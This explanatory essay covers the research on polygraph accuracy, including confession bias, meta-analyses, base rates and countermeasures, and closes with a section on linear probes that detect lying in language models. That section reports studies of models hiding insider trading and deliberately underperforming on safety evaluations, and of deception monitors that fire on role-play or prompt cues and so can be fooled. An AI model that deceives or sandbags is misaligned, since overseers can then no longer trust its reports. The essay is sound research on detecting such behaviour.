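To measure a test's accuracy, researchers need ground truth: knowledge of who lied that doesn't come from the test itself. In an experiment they have it because they assign who will lie. In a police case they have to establish it afterwards, usually from a confession. A suspect who confesses counts as guilty, and the confession clears the other suspects in the case. Researchers then have someone who knows nothing about the cases rescore these people's charts, and they compare the new scores with the confessions.

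Confessions are not an independent check on the polygraph's accuracy, because getting them is one of the main reasons police use it. According to Iacono, police tend to give the test when they have little other evidence and don't expect to solve the case without a confession. They test suspects until one fails, then question that person. Nobody questions a guilty suspect who passes, and an innocent suspect who fails has nothing to confess, so confessions reveal neither of these errors.

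Rescoring the charts does not recover the missing mistakes, because a second scorer nearly always agrees with the first. When researchers rescored 267 Canadian police charts, the new scores correlated at 0.93 with the original examiners' scores.

### A coin flip with a perfect record

Critics use a thought experiment to show how large the effect could be. In it, police have 400 cases, each with one guilty and one innocent suspect. Their lie detector test is worthless, so anyone who takes it has an even chance of failing. The examiner tests one suspect at random and tests the other only if the first passes. Police question only those who fail, and only guilty people confess.

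| What happens | Cases | Confirmed results in the files |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty suspect goes first and fails | 100 | 100 guilty people who failed |
| Guilty suspect goes first and passes, innocent suspect fails | 50 | None |
| Guilty suspect goes first and passes, innocent suspect passes | 50 | None |
| Innocent suspect goes first and fails | 100 | None |
| Innocent suspect goes first and passes, guilty suspect fails | 50 | 50 guilty people who failed, 50 innocent people who passed |
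| Innocent suspect goes first and passes, guilty suspect passes | 50 | None |

Confessions solve 150 cases. In those cases, 150 guilty people failed the test and 50 innocent people passed. A researcher who checks the results against the confessions will find 200 correct results and no errors. But the examiner gave 600 tests and got 300 of them wrong, and all the errors are in the 250 unsolved cases.

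### How closely real cases resemble the example

The example assumes that guilty people who pass never confess. The National Research Council works through a less extreme version, in which 300 guilty suspects take a test that catches two-thirds of them. Of the 200 who fail, 60 (30 percent) confess. Of the 100 who pass, 10 (10 percent) confess. A researcher sees 70 confirmed liars, 60 of whom failed, and concludes that the test catches 86 percent of liars when it catches 67 percent.

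The apparent odds that a liar fails are the true odds multiplied by the confession ratio, which is how many times as likely liars who fail are to confess as liars who pass. When the true odds are 2 to 1 and the ratio is 3, the apparent odds are 6 to 1, or 86 percent. With the same ratio, a test that catches 80 percent of liars appears to catch 92 percent. In the coin-flip example the ratio is infinite, so any test that catches anyone looks perfect. Field studies generally omit the information needed to estimate the real ratio, such as whether a suspect confessed as a direct result of failing.

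Patrick and Iacono tried to avoid this problem in a study with the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. They chose cases in which nobody had confessed after the test, then looked for later confessions obtained in other ways. Iacono reports that the test had correctly classified only 57 percent of the people these confessions cleared. The researchers could not calculate the test's accuracy for guilty suspects because the police had generally stopped investigating once someone failed, much as in the thought experiment. The 57 percent figure may overstate the test's accuracy, since the cases that stayed open were mostly ones where nobody had clearly failed.

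Researchers can also identify innocent people through wrongful convictions. Honts and colleagues cite Bonpasse's 2013 study of wrongly convicted people, in which 62.9 percent of the polygraph tests taken before conviction supported the defendant's innocence. This sample probably makes the test look worse than it is, because innocent suspects who pass are less likely to end up in court.

The example also assumes that innocent people never confess, but some do. If an innocent suspect fails and then confesses, the files record a correct result. *Meta-Analytic Survey of Criterion Accuracy of Validated Polygraph Techniques*, a 2011 review by Gougler, Nelson and colleagues for the American Polygraph Association, describes a small study in which one of six truthful participants falsely confessed. The researchers dropped that person and reported perfect accuracy. Real investigations may carry a similar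 risk. Honts estimated in 2017 that the FBI's practice of treating inconclusive results as deceptive would subject 83 percent of innocent examinees to interrogation.

Some evidence suggests that confessions distort the results less than critics fear. Krapohl, Shull and Ryan (2002), in *Does the Confession Criterion in Case Selection Inflate Polygraph Accuracy Estimates?*, compared guilty people who had confessed with guilty people caught by other means, all from one large US government programme. They found no difference in scores or decisions. If confessions were filtering out most of the missed liars, the people caught by other means should have passed more often. But a failed test can also lead investigators to look harder for other evidence, and the comparison does not cover innocent people who failed.

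Defenders object that critics treat a thought experiment as evidence. Honts and Thurber published a reply in the American Polygraph Association's journal in 2019, questioning in the title whether the argument is "Reason or Fantasy". The objection has some merit, because Iacono himself reports that accuracy in about a dozen confession-based studies ranged from about 50 percent for innocent people to nearly 100 percent for guilty ones. If real selection were as strict as in the example, hardly any of those errors about innocent people would have reached the files. The example cannot show that the test is worthless in real cases, but it does show that a high score in a confession-based study is compatible with almost any true accuracy above zero.

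### Pooled results since 2003

Supporters of the test have published two large pooled analyses since the National Research Council's 2003 review. Gougler and colleagues combined 38 studies so that the American Polygraph Association could tell its members which techniques met a new accuracy requirement. The association added an addendum on one Utah technique in 2020. Honts and colleagues used broader criteria, accepting almost any English-language study of a specific-incident comparison question test up to July 2018. Of their 138 datasets, 59 were too recent for the National Research Council's review.

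| | Gougler and colleagues | Honts and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 3,723 examinations | 11,053 decisions |
| Correct, leaving out inconclusive results | 87% | 86% in 11 typical studies |
| Inconclusive | 13% | 10% of guilty people, 18% of innocent people |
| Correct, counting inconclusive results as failures | About 76% | Between about 70% and 77% |

The last row is calculated from the two above it. For single-issue tests, Gougler and colleagues give a slightly higher figure of 89 percent correct, with 11 percent inconclusive.

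The reviewers left two techniques out of these averages because their reported accuracy, above 99 percent, was so much higher than that of the others. The developers of both techniques had taken part in the studies that tested them. For two replication studies of one technique, the reviewers first received data only on the cases that the scorers had got right.

Honts and colleagues' main measure is a correlation between guilt and the test result, with an inconclusive result counted as halfway between the two verdicts. It is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect test. If a test has no inconclusive results and is equally accurate with liars and truth tellers, a correlation of r means it is right (1 + r)/2 of the time. The pooled correlation was 0.69, which corresponds to about 85 percent accuracy. It was 0.64 (about 82 percent) in experiments and 0.76 (about 88 percent) in field studies.

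The results behind these averages vary widely. Honts and colleagues attribute about 93 percent of the variation between datasets to real differences rather than chance, but they could not explain most of it. They found no sign that small studies with unfavorable results were missing. However, their check cannot detect a bias that nearly all the field studies share, and pooling the studies does not remove it.

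William Iacono and Gershon Ben-Shakhar reached a very different conclusion in *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique* (2019). They accept that the test does better than chance but maintain that its error rate is unknown. They also accuse the test's supporters of misrepresenting the 2003 review by citing it as evidence that the test is at least 90 percent accurate. The critics are right about this, because the National Research Council's accuracy index is not a percentage of correct verdicts, and its committee rejected reliance on an index that high in practice.

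The two sides disagree less about the quality of the research than their tone suggests. Honts and colleagues call the critics' review "particularly egregious", but they also describe the methods of the field studies as "surprisingly and disturbingly invariant". They acknowledge that almost all of those studies rely on confessions, and that many of the researchers work professionally in polygraph testing or testify as experts for one side or the other. There are many more studies than in 2003, but most of the new field studies have the same weakness as the old ones.

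### Estimating accuracy without confessions

In 2013 the Israeli psychologist Avital Ginton published a method for estimating the test's accuracy without knowing who lied. It uses criminal cases in which two people, such as an accuser and an accused, give opposing accounts and both take a polygraph test. One of them must be lying, so if both pass or both fail, the test has made exactly one mistake.

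Suppose the test is right with probability p for each person. The two results will be opposite if both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability p² + (1 − p)². A coin flip gives opposite results in half of all pairs, while a test that is right 80 percent of the time gives them in 68 percent (0.64 + 0.04). A researcher can therefore estimate p from the share of pairs with opposite results. The researcher can also estimate separate error rates for liars and truth tellers by comparing the number of pairs in which both people failed with the number in which both passed.

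Ginton estimated that the test correctly classified 94 percent of liars and 83.5 percent of truthful people, excluding the 20 percent of cases that were inconclusive. When every test had to end in a verdict, the estimates fell to 80 percent for both groups.

The calculation assumes that the two results in a pair are independent. An examiner who passes the accuser may then expect the accused to fail. If that expectation affects the second test, opposite results will become more common without the test becoming more accurate. If this influence caused a test no better than a coin flip to give opposite results in 68 percent of pairs, the method would estimate the test's accuracy at 80 percent. The method also assumes that each pair contains exactly one liar, which may not be true if two people honestly remember an event differently.

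Iacono and Ben-Shakhar criticised the paired-test method in their 2019 review. Ginton defended it in *A critical examination of Iacono and Ben‐Shakhar's critique of Ginton's innovative technique* (2020), and Ben-Shakhar and Iacono replied in *Fallacies in the estimation of the validity of the Comparison Question Polygraph* (2021). Honts and colleagues think the method counts against the critics, because studies of paired tests should give lower figures if confessions greatly inflated field accuracy. The two such studies gave correlations of 0.80 and 0.72, compared with an average of 0.71 for field studies. The argument is reasonable and probably the best evidence that the bias from confessions is modest, but it rests on two studies and on the assumption of independence.

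The National Research Council suggested other ways to get better evidence. Examiners could record exactly when each person admitted something and whether a failed test prompted the admission. Agencies could send trained actors to real examinations as job applicants, with some told to lie. Researchers could take spies who were caught without the polygraph and compare their old charts with those of randomly chosen colleagues. Or an agency could file test results away unused and wait for the truth to emerge by other means.

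All of this would be expensive, and agencies that trust the polygraph may consider it unethical to ignore a failed test. The National Research Council doubted that a definitive trial would ever be possible, partly because volunteers told to lie when the stakes were high would be more likely to drop out. Still, medical researchers have faced similar obstacles and reduced them. Accuracy in real cases is unknown today largely because nobody has collected the right data, and better data could at least narrow the range of estimates.

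### Whether higher stakes help or hurt

Good field data are lacking, and although researchers know who is lying in an experiment, the stakes are low. According to the National Research Council, higher stakes might make liars easier to detect, in which case experiments underestimate the test's accuracy, or might make innocent people more afraid of a false accusation, in which case experiments overestimate it. Both could happen at once, so that more liars and more innocent people would fail the test.

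In Honts and colleagues' data, the correlation rises from 0.61 when participants had nothing to gain to 0.65 when they could earn a reward and 0.76 when the result had real consequences. Among the experiments alone, the difference between some reward and no reward could be due to chance. The large increase appears in the datasets with real consequences, but nearly all of these are field studies, where researchers rely on confessions to establish guilt instead of knowing who is guilty.

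The bias would not have to be large to explain the increase from about 82 percent correct in experiments to about 88 percent in field studies. By the odds rule, correct results would need to be only 1.6 times as likely as errors to end up among the confirmed cases. In the National Research Council's example, the ratio was 3.

In the studies with real consequences, innocent people received inconclusive results more often than guilty people did, which fits the prediction about innocent people. In the experiments there was little difference. Fear of a false accusation could have moved some innocent people's scores from truthful towards deceptive. But the pattern could also arise because guilty people with inconclusive results may face less pressure to confess and so drop out of the data.

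Stakes also matter for what Iacono calls friendly tests, which defence lawyers arrange privately for their clients. Iacono argues that a guilty client has little to fear, because nobody else needs to know about a failure, and is therefore more likely to pass. He knew of no studies of such tests. His argument assumes that fear drives the reactions. If the significance of the question matters more, as the salience view holds, a private test might work nearly as well as a police one.

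In real cases, unlike in experiments, a suspect may have denied the crime many times before the test. Iacono suggests that reactions to the accusation fade with repetition, while the comparison questions are still new. This would help guilty suspects pass.

### Charts scored by computer

Computer programs have scored polygraph charts for decades, and some recent ones use machine learning. A program removes the scorer's biases and fatigue, but its developers still need example charts correctly labeled as truthful or deceptive.

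The most striking recent result comes from Heo and Hwang (2025), in *Development of a Deep-Learning-Based Computerized Scoring Algorithm*. They recruited 92 young adults in South Korea. Half acted out a scenario in which they cleaned an office and stole a ring from a desk drawer, and half only cleaned the office. All of them then denied the theft during a polygraph test. After discarding recordings spoiled by movement, Heo and Hwang trained neural networks on the signals from 78 tests and compared the results with two older programs:

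| Result | New neural network | PolyScore | OSS-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thieves judged deceptive | 41 | 17 | 24 |
| Thieves judged truthful | 0 | 6 | 18 |
| Thieves with an inconclusive result | 1 | 19 | 0 |
| Others judged truthful | 36 | 15 | 28 |
| Others judged deceptive | 0 | 5 | 7 |
| Others with an inconclusive result | 0 | 16 | 1 |

The labels came from the scenarios, so every answer that a "thief" gave about the ring counted as a lie, and every answer from the other group counted as true. These labels are reliable, but they describe who acted out a theft. A network could learn to recognise anything that distinguished the two groups, including the memory of taking the ring.

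The way Heo and Hwang tested the network may also have made it look better than it is. Each test contained nine pairs of questions, for 702 pairs in all. They divided the pairs into ten groups, trained the network on nine groups and tested it on the tenth, then repeated this for each group. If pairs from the same person fell into both the training and the test data, the network could have learned to recognise that person's way of reacting and matched it to the label, an advantage PolyScore and OSS-3 did not have. To rule this out, researchers would have to keep all of each person's data on one side of the split or, better still, test the network on new people.

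*Using Polygraph to Detect Passengers Carrying Illegal Items* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2019) also took its labels from assigned roles. Students in China packed a suitcase, in some cases with fake drugs or a fake bomb, and denied carrying anything illegal. In the first experiment, with 78 students, a statistical classifier correctly identified 84 percent of the "smugglers" and 83 percent of the others. The questions were about personal details and the suitcase's contents, so this was not a standard comparison question test.

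Heo and Hwang hope to connect polygraphs at investigation agencies across South Korea to a central server and retrain the network on the data. Real cases would make the data more realistic, but someone would have to label them. If the labels came from confessions, the network would be trained on cases that the polygraph had helped to select. A network trained on the 200 confirmed charts in the coin-flip example would learn to tell failed charts from passed ones. Its results would then match the confessions almost perfectly, but it would detect liars no better than a coin flip.

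### Surveys of scientists

Courts and commentators have sometimes turned to expert opinion instead. In two early surveys of the Society for Psychophysiological Research, whose members study links between mind and body, about 61 percent agreed that polygraph interpretation was "a useful diagnostic tool when considered with other available information". Supporters cite this as evidence of scientific approval. Iacono objects that the question did not mention the comparison question test, its accuracy or its use in court.

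He and David Lykken published more specific surveys in 1997. They sent questions to members of the same society, of whom 91 percent replied, and to distinguished members of the American Psychological Association's general psychology division, of whom 74 percent replied. Synnott, Dietzel and Ioannou (2015), in *A review of the polygraph*, give the results on whether each test rests on sound scientific principles:

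| | Psychophysiologists | General psychologists |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison question test | 36% | 30% |
| Concealed information test | 77% | 72% |

Only about a quarter of respondents thought courts should admit the results of comparison question tests. Iacono and Lykken are prominent critics of the test, but they took their description of it from David Raskin, one of its leading defenders. The high response rates also make it unlikely that only opponents replied. Respondents who considered themselves well informed about the test answered much like everyone else.

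The surveys are almost 30 years old, and they measure what scientists thought of the theory rather than how often the test is right. But the distinction between the two tests has lasted. In *The Polygraph*, a debate hosted by the British security research centre CREST, one speaker says the polygraph's accuracy and usefulness depend entirely on the type of test, and rates the concealed information test the best.

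## Why a test can be accurate without measuring lying

Suppose researchers could reliably determine who was lying in real cases and found that the comparison question test is right 85 percent of the time. They would know how often its verdicts are correct, but not what it responds to. In a mock theft, a test that responded only to the memory of taking the money would be as accurate as one that responded to the lie, because the people who remember taking it are the same people who lie about it.

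Psychologists distinguish two kinds of validity. Criterion validity is accuracy, or how well a test's results agree with ground truth in the cases studied. Construct validity is how well theory and evidence show that a test measures what its users say it measures. The National Research Council illustrates the difference with airport X-ray machines. Trials with real luggage show how accurate the machine and its operators are for the objects and hiding places tested. Knowing how different materials appear in an X-ray image gives a reason to expect the machine to reveal a weapon hidden in a way that nobody has tested.

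Polygraph research consists almost entirely of accuracy trials. In 2003 the National Research Council had "not found any serious effort at construct validation".

### From a lie to a verdict

An examiner who concludes from a chart that someone lied assumes that the lie caused a mental state, which caused a bodily reaction. The instrument records the reaction as a signal, and the scorer turns the signal into a number that determines the verdict. At each step, a liar can fail to produce the expected result, and a truthful person can produce it for some other reason.

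The National Research Council found no scientific evidence that lying has the same psychological significance for everyone. Yet researchers often assume that a lie causes a particular mental state. Heo and Hwang, for instance, state without qualification that lies trigger arousal during a polygraph test.

Even in one person, the effect of a lie can depend on the circumstances. *When Pinocchio's nose does not grow* reports an experiment in which people committed a mock theft and then answered questions in a brain scanner. They believed a lie detector was on during some parts of the questioning and off during others. Some brain regions were more active during lies overall. In two others, including an area around the right hippocampus, activity rose during lies only when people thought the detector was on. Truthful people can also become aroused, for instance if they fear being disbelieved.

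People's bodies can react differently to the same mental state, and a given reaction can have more than one cause. Two branches of the nervous system control heart rate, for example, so several mechanisms can produce the same change in it. The National Research Council quotes an early critic of Marston's 1917 work, who wrote that bodily changes are a sign of "'something doing,' but not of any particular kind of activity".

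Recording the reaction is mostly an engineering problem, but it can distort the result. In 2003 some polygraphs still displayed the skin's electrical resistance, although researchers had known for decades that conductance is more useful. Resistance is the inverse of conductance, so the same rise in conductance looks larger on these displays when a person's skin conducts poorly. If conductance rises from 5 to 6 microsiemens, resistance falls by about 33 kilohms. If it rises from 10 to 11, resistance falls by about 9 kilohms.

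Scoring rules can make scorers agree without making them right. The National Research Council imagines an agency that writes ever more precise instructions without knowing the best way to score a chart. Its scorers may all make the same mistake, whereas scorers using their own methods would make different mistakes that partly cancel out. Computer scoring has a similar weakness. Developers at Johns Hopkins University built a program from a subset of 10,000 features of the recorded signals, apparently with little theory about why those features would relate to lying.

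The verdict depends on the cutoff, and often also on an examiner who has watched and listened to the person. The National Research Council suggests measuring the chart's contribution with an experiment like a placebo-controlled drug trial. Some people would take a real test, while for others the machine would display someone else's chart without the examiner or the examinee knowing. If real charts led to more correct verdicts, the difference would show how much they add. The Council found no study that had done this.

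An accuracy figure covers the whole chain from lie to verdict at once. A high figure means either that each step led to the next often enough in the people tested, or that the verdicts were correct for reasons unrelated to the lie.

### Subtracting one reaction from another

Researchers try to isolate the effect of lying with the subtractive method. They compare two conditions that they assume differ only in lying, and they attribute any difference in the results to the lie:

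effect of lying = reaction when lying − reaction when telling the truth

A polygraph scorer compares a suspect's reactions to relevant and comparison questions. But a guilty suspect usually lies on both, so the scorer is comparing two lies. An innocent suspect gives one true answer and one false one, but the questions also differ in subject, vagueness and seriousness.

The method also assumes that adding a lie leaves everything else unchanged, but this can be false. In the brain scanner experiment, some of the extra activity required both a lie and the belief that the lie could be detected. If people had been scanned only while they believed the detector was on, the researchers might have attributed all the extra activity to lying.

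Better designs can reduce the problem. Brain imaging researchers have often used one of them, the differentiation of deception paradigm, which is meant to isolate lying itself. According to *Current Research and Potential Applications of the Concealed Information Test*, most imaging studies have found more activity in parts of the prefrontal cortex when people lie or conceal knowledge, but even studies with similar procedures have not fully replicated one another. Experimenters also often tell participants when to lie. *Meta-analytic connectivity modelling of deception-related brain regions* notes that these participants, unlike real liars, do not have to decide whether to be truthful or to gain something by lying.

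The concealed information test allows a cleaner comparison, because the difference between the true detail and the false ones matters only to someone who knows about the crime. *Broadening the Use of the Concealed Information Test in the Field* explains that the test assesses a person's memory of a crime detail and does not directly aim to detect deception. Investigators still have to find out how the person learned the detail.

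### From "liars react" to "people who react are lying"

In an experiment, researchers know who is lying and measure what share of those people react, whereas an examiner sees a reaction and has to judge how likely it is that the person is lying. Confusing these two probabilities is called the fallacy of the transposed conditional, or the prosecutor's fallacy. A prosecutor may tell a jury how likely a test result would be if the defendant were innocent, and the jury may mistake this for the probability that the defendant is innocent given the result. The National Research Council mentions that this confusion has led to at least one jury's decision being overturned.

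The two probabilities are related as follows, where the vertical bar means "given":

P(reaction | lie) × P(lie) = P(lie | reaction) × P(reaction)

Both sides of the equation give the probability that a person is lying and reacts. Suppose 100 of 1,000 people are lying, and that 80 percent of liars and 20 percent of truthful people react. Then 80 liars and 180 truthful people react, so only 80 of the 260 people who react, or 31 percent, are lying. In the equation, 0.80 × 0.10 and 0.31 × 0.26 both come to about 0.08.

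A failed test is weaker evidence of lying when fewer of the people tested are lying. The National Research Council considers a test with an accuracy index of 0.80 and a cutoff that catches half of all liars. If half the suspects in a criminal investigation are lying, there is an 81 percent chance that a suspect who fails is lying. If an agency uses the same test to screen employees, of whom one in 1,000 is lying, the chance that an employee who fails is lying is 0.4 percent.

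A reaction would prove that someone was lying only if truthful people never reacted. If that were true, a reaction would be conclusive even on a test that missed half of all liars. Likewise, *Prospects of functional magnetic resonance imaging as lie detector* explains that researchers can validly deduce a mental function from a pattern of brain activity only if the pattern never occurs without that function. In practice, a single brain state can accompany many mental states, and vice versa.

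### One detector, different people

Even if the proportion of liars stays the same, a test can become less accurate because the link between lying and arousal changes. Imagine a detector that responds only to arousal. It fires on 90 percent of aroused people and 10 percent of calm people, whether or not they are lying. (For a comparison question test, "aroused" would mean more aroused by the relevant question than by the comparison question.)

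Suppose 90 percent of liars and 10 percent of truth tellers are aroused. Out of 100 liars, the detector flags 81 of the 90 who are aroused and 1 of the 10 who are calm, for a sensitivity of 82 percent. Out of 100 truth tellers, it flags 9 of the 10 who are aroused and 9 of the 90 who are calm, for a false positive rate of 18 percent.

Now suppose the setting is more frightening, and 40 of every 100 truth tellers are aroused. The detector fires on 36 of those 40 and on six of the 60 calm ones, so the false positive rate rises to 42 percent. If only half of liars are aroused, perhaps because they have told the same lie many times, sensitivity falls to 50 percent.

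| Liars who are aroused | Truth tellers who are aroused | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Share of positive results that are correct, if half the people are lying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 82% | 18% | 82% |
| 90% | 40% | 82% | 42% | 66% |
| 50% | 10% | 50% | 18% | 74% |
| 50% | 40% | 50% | 42% | 54% |

The detector is equally good at detecting arousal in every row, but in the last row it is hardly better than a coin flip at detecting lies. A researcher who tested it only on the people in the first row would correctly report that it was right 82 percent of the time, but could not tell from those data how it would perform in the other rows.

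A better sensor would not help much. Even if it detected arousal perfectly, the test would still label 40 percent of the truth tellers in the last row as liars and miss half of the liars.

To find out which row applies to real suspects, researchers would need an independent measure of how much each question troubles people, such as Offe and Offe's stress ratings. In 2003 the National Research Council knew of no mock-crime study that had reported such a measure.

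### When a correlate is good enough

A correlate of lying can still be a good guide, but only if the people and the setting resemble those in which researchers tested it. The National Research Council argues that if a polygraph test works in a mock crime, one can conclude only that it works for similar people in similar situations. The test might or might not work with a real crime, with people from other cultures, or with an examiner who words the questions slightly differently. Researchers can study some of these changes but never every combination, so a good theory helps by identifying which changes are likely to matter.

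Other causes of the same reaction also have to be rare, or someone has to measure them. An examiner who knows that a suspect witnessed the crime can allow for the effect of that memory. If a personality trait turned out to affect the results, scorers could in principle adjust for it. A fear of being disbelieved is much harder to allow for, because the examiner may not know about it.

Finally, nobody should have a reason to manipulate the correlate. A patient with cancer usually wants the test to find it, but a guilty suspect wants to pass. The score depends on the difference between two reactions, so strengthening the reaction to the comparison question has the same effect as suppressing the reaction to the relevant question. The National Research Council lists several ways to strengthen it, including biting the tongue, stepping on a tack hidden in a shoe, and imagining something exciting.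 The instrument then correctly records a real reaction, but that reaction makes a lying suspect appear truthful.

A test can perform well in trials because no participant tried to beat it. The committee found no research on people with both a strong motive and extensive training, so nobody outside the intelligence agencies can say how often a spy would beat the test. Innocent people also have reason to try, and there is evidence that some methods of beating the test make them look more deceptive.

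### The comparison with medicine

Defenders of the polygraph can reply that doctors make good use of imperfect tests, such as measuring eye pressure to look for glaucoma. In an illustration from the National Research Council, a cutoff that catches 90 percent of people with glaucoma also flags half of those with healthy eyes. The test is still useful if missing the disease is much worse than examining a healthy eye again. A test can also be useful without a complete theory of why it works. A detective choosing which suspect to investigate first is better off with a reliable correlate of guilt than with none, whatever explains the correlation.

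The committee accepted much of this argument. It considered the polygraph closely analogous to a medical diagnostic test and noted that polygraph studies report accuracy comparable to that of various medical tests. It allowed that bodily measurements might be accurate enough to be useful in some settings even if the theory behind them was weak. It also accepted that some psychological tests built without a theory support fairly confident conclusions, because they have a solid record of accuracy with people like those being tested.

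But the committee did not think the comparison justified relying on the polygraph for security screening. It expected accuracy to fall in general use, as it often does with medical tests. It also pointed out that doctors can follow an imperfect test with a better one, such as a biopsy after a suspicious mammogram or a high result on a blood test for prostate cancer. According to the National Research Council, there is no known test more accurate than the polygraph that could follow it in security screening. Agencies have to rely on detailed investigations instead, which are expensive.

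The polygraph also lacks the kind of track record that could make up for a weak theory. The National Research Council had theoretical reasons to doubt the test for certain people and situations, and research had not resolved those doubts. To justify screening by its track record alone, an agency would need results from many active spies, saboteurs or terrorists, and the committee thought it unlikely that anyone would ever collect such results. The medical comparison is more persuasive when police are investigating a specific incident, if the suspects resemble the people in the studies and the police treat a failed test as a reason to look for other evidence.

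## What AI lie detectors have been found to track

Lie detectors for AI systems, like the polygraph, may respond to something that accompanies lying rather than to lying itself. Instead of sweat and blood pressure, researchers measure the internal activity of a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. They have a large advantage over polygraph researchers because they can ask the same model the same question many times, changing one condition at a time.

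### How a linear probe works

A language model processes text in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. The model has many layers, and each layer represents every token as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. The most common kind of detector, a linear probe, multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here the x's are the activations and the w's are the weights. To set the weights, researchers collect honest and deceptive examples. A training program then adjusts the weights until the deceptive examples score higher than the honest ones.

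The program has no definition of lying, so it can use any difference between the two sets. Suppose a model's activations consist of just two numbers. The first is 1 if the model's statement is false, and the second is 1 if the model has instructions to deceive. Probe A puts all its weight on the first number and probe B on the second.

| Case | False statement | Instructions to deceive | Probe A's score | Probe B's score |
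|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest training example | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Deceptive training example | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Lie without instructions | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| True statement despite instructions | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Both probes separate the training examples perfectly but give different results for the last two cases. The training examples give no reason to prefer A over B. The subtractive method in brain imaging has the same weakness.

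With thousands of activations, a probe has far more ways to fit its training data without detecting lies. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, point out that many sets of weights will fit the data if there are fewer examples than activations. They list what earlier probes turned out to track, including negation, how probable the text was, scenarios that involve deception, and writing style.

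### A probe trained on instructions to deceive

Much of the later work starts from a probe that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues described in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025). *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the probe's training examples, which come in pairs. One example in each pair begins with the instruction "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world", and the other replaces "honest" with "deceptive". After both instructions, the researchers insert the same statement as the model's reply, such as one that begins "The blue whale is the". They ignore the last five tokens so that the probe cannot learn from whether the statement turns out to be true.

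The probe is meant to detect an intention to deceive rather than a factual error. But the two halves of the training data differ only in the instruction, and the model does not choose what to say in either. A probe can therefore do well in training by detecting the effects of the instruction, whether or not those effects also occur when a model decides to lie.

The probe nevertheless worked well on some very different material. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported accuracy indexes above 0.96 when they tested it on models that concealed insider trading or deliberately underperformed on safety evaluations.

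A detector with an index that high can still miss many lies. If the scores for lies and for honest responses follow bell curves of equal width, a detector that falsely flags 1 percent of honest responses catches only about 56 percent of lies with an index of 0.96, and about 72 percent with an index of 0.98. A low false positive rate matters for AI systems because they produce huge numbers of responses, most of them presumably honest.

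### False alarms on fiction, jokes and translations

The probe sometimes fired on completely honest responses, and Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues acknowledged that it might detect the topic of deception rather than deception itself. Earlier probes had similar problems. Natarajan and colleagues cite Levinstein and Herrmann, who showed that some probes misclassified negated versions of statements they had been trained on. They also cite a 2024 evaluation by Levy of a detector trained on honest and dishonest instructions. The detector caught most lies but also fired on much that wasn't a lie, and Levy concluded that it mainly distinguished recalling facts from other tasks, such as writing science fiction.

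Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested two of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probes on responses that resemble deception but are not meant to mislead anyone. In some, the model was being sarcastic or playing a game called "Wrong Answers Only". In others, it spoke as a medieval peasant or an alien with limited knowledge of Earth, recited a deceptive line as an actor, or translated such a line. The probes often had high false positive rates on these responses.

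Gupta and colleagues infer that the probes respond to surface cues and framing, and suggest high-stakes vocabulary, villainous characters, role-play and negative sentiment as possible causes. Their tests show that the probes can fire when nobody is trying to deceive, but not which of these causes is responsible. In at least one of their examples the statement is true, since the alien correctly names Russia as the largest country.

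### Fifteen personas with false beliefs

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tried to identify the causes by setting truth against one possible confound at a time. They began with 15 personas whose beliefs contradict the facts. Five exist in the real world, such as a flat-earther and an astrologer. Five come from fiction, including a wizard from *Harry Potter* and a Party member from *1984*. Five are historical, such as a medieval physician.

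The researchers asked three models, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B, 1,486 questions about which a persona holds a false belief. Each model answered every question once as a helpful assistant and once as the persona, which gave 8,916 responses. For example, when asked whether the Moon landing was staged, a model answered correctly as an assistant but claimed as a conspiracy theorist that the government had faked it. The instructions described the persona but did not tell the model what to answer. One of the researchers checked the responses by hand, and the team kept only questions that every model answered correctly as an assistant.

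Von Klinski and colleagues then applied eight probes from earlier work, one of them in two versions. When each response came after the instruction that had produced it, most probes separated true from false answers well, with accuracy indexes between 0.86 and 0.94 on Llama. But every false answer came after a persona instruction and every true answer after the assistant instruction, so a probe could get a perfect score by detecting only which instruction was present.

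To remove this clue, the researchers placed both answers after the persona instruction, so the conspiracy theorist gave the false answer in one example and the assistant's true answer in the other. The index for Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' instruction-trained probe fell from 0.862 to 0.438, slightly worse than guessing.

### Truth against likelihood, belief and compliance

Even with the same instruction, the true and false answers differ in other ways. A model playing a conspiracy theorist is more likely to give the false answer, that answer agrees with the persona's belief, and giving it follows the instruction. Von Klinski and colleagues built a separate test for each of these differences:

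- **Likelihood:** The model plays a game that awards points for wrong answers. After a series of rounds in which wrong answers earn points, it is more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one.
- **Persona belief:** The instructions describe a character, Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13. They do not require the model to agree with her. The true answer, 42, contradicts her belief.
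- **Compliance:** The instructions require an answer in square brackets. The true answer to 7 + 6 appears in round brackets, as (13), and a false one in square brackets, as [11].

The table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B and leaves out three of the weaker probes. An index of 0 means a probe always ranks true and false answers the wrong way round.

| What the probe was trained on | Personas, original instructions | Personas, same instruction | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
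|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Instructions to be honest or untruthful | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Role-play with a reason to lie or tell the truth | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| True and false facts | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
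| True and false answers to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| Facts plus instructions to answer wrongly (the new probe) | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The probe trained on true and false answers to the same prompt hardly changed when both answers followed the persona instruction. This supports the researchers' explanation, because the right label could not be inferred from the prompt during that probe's training.

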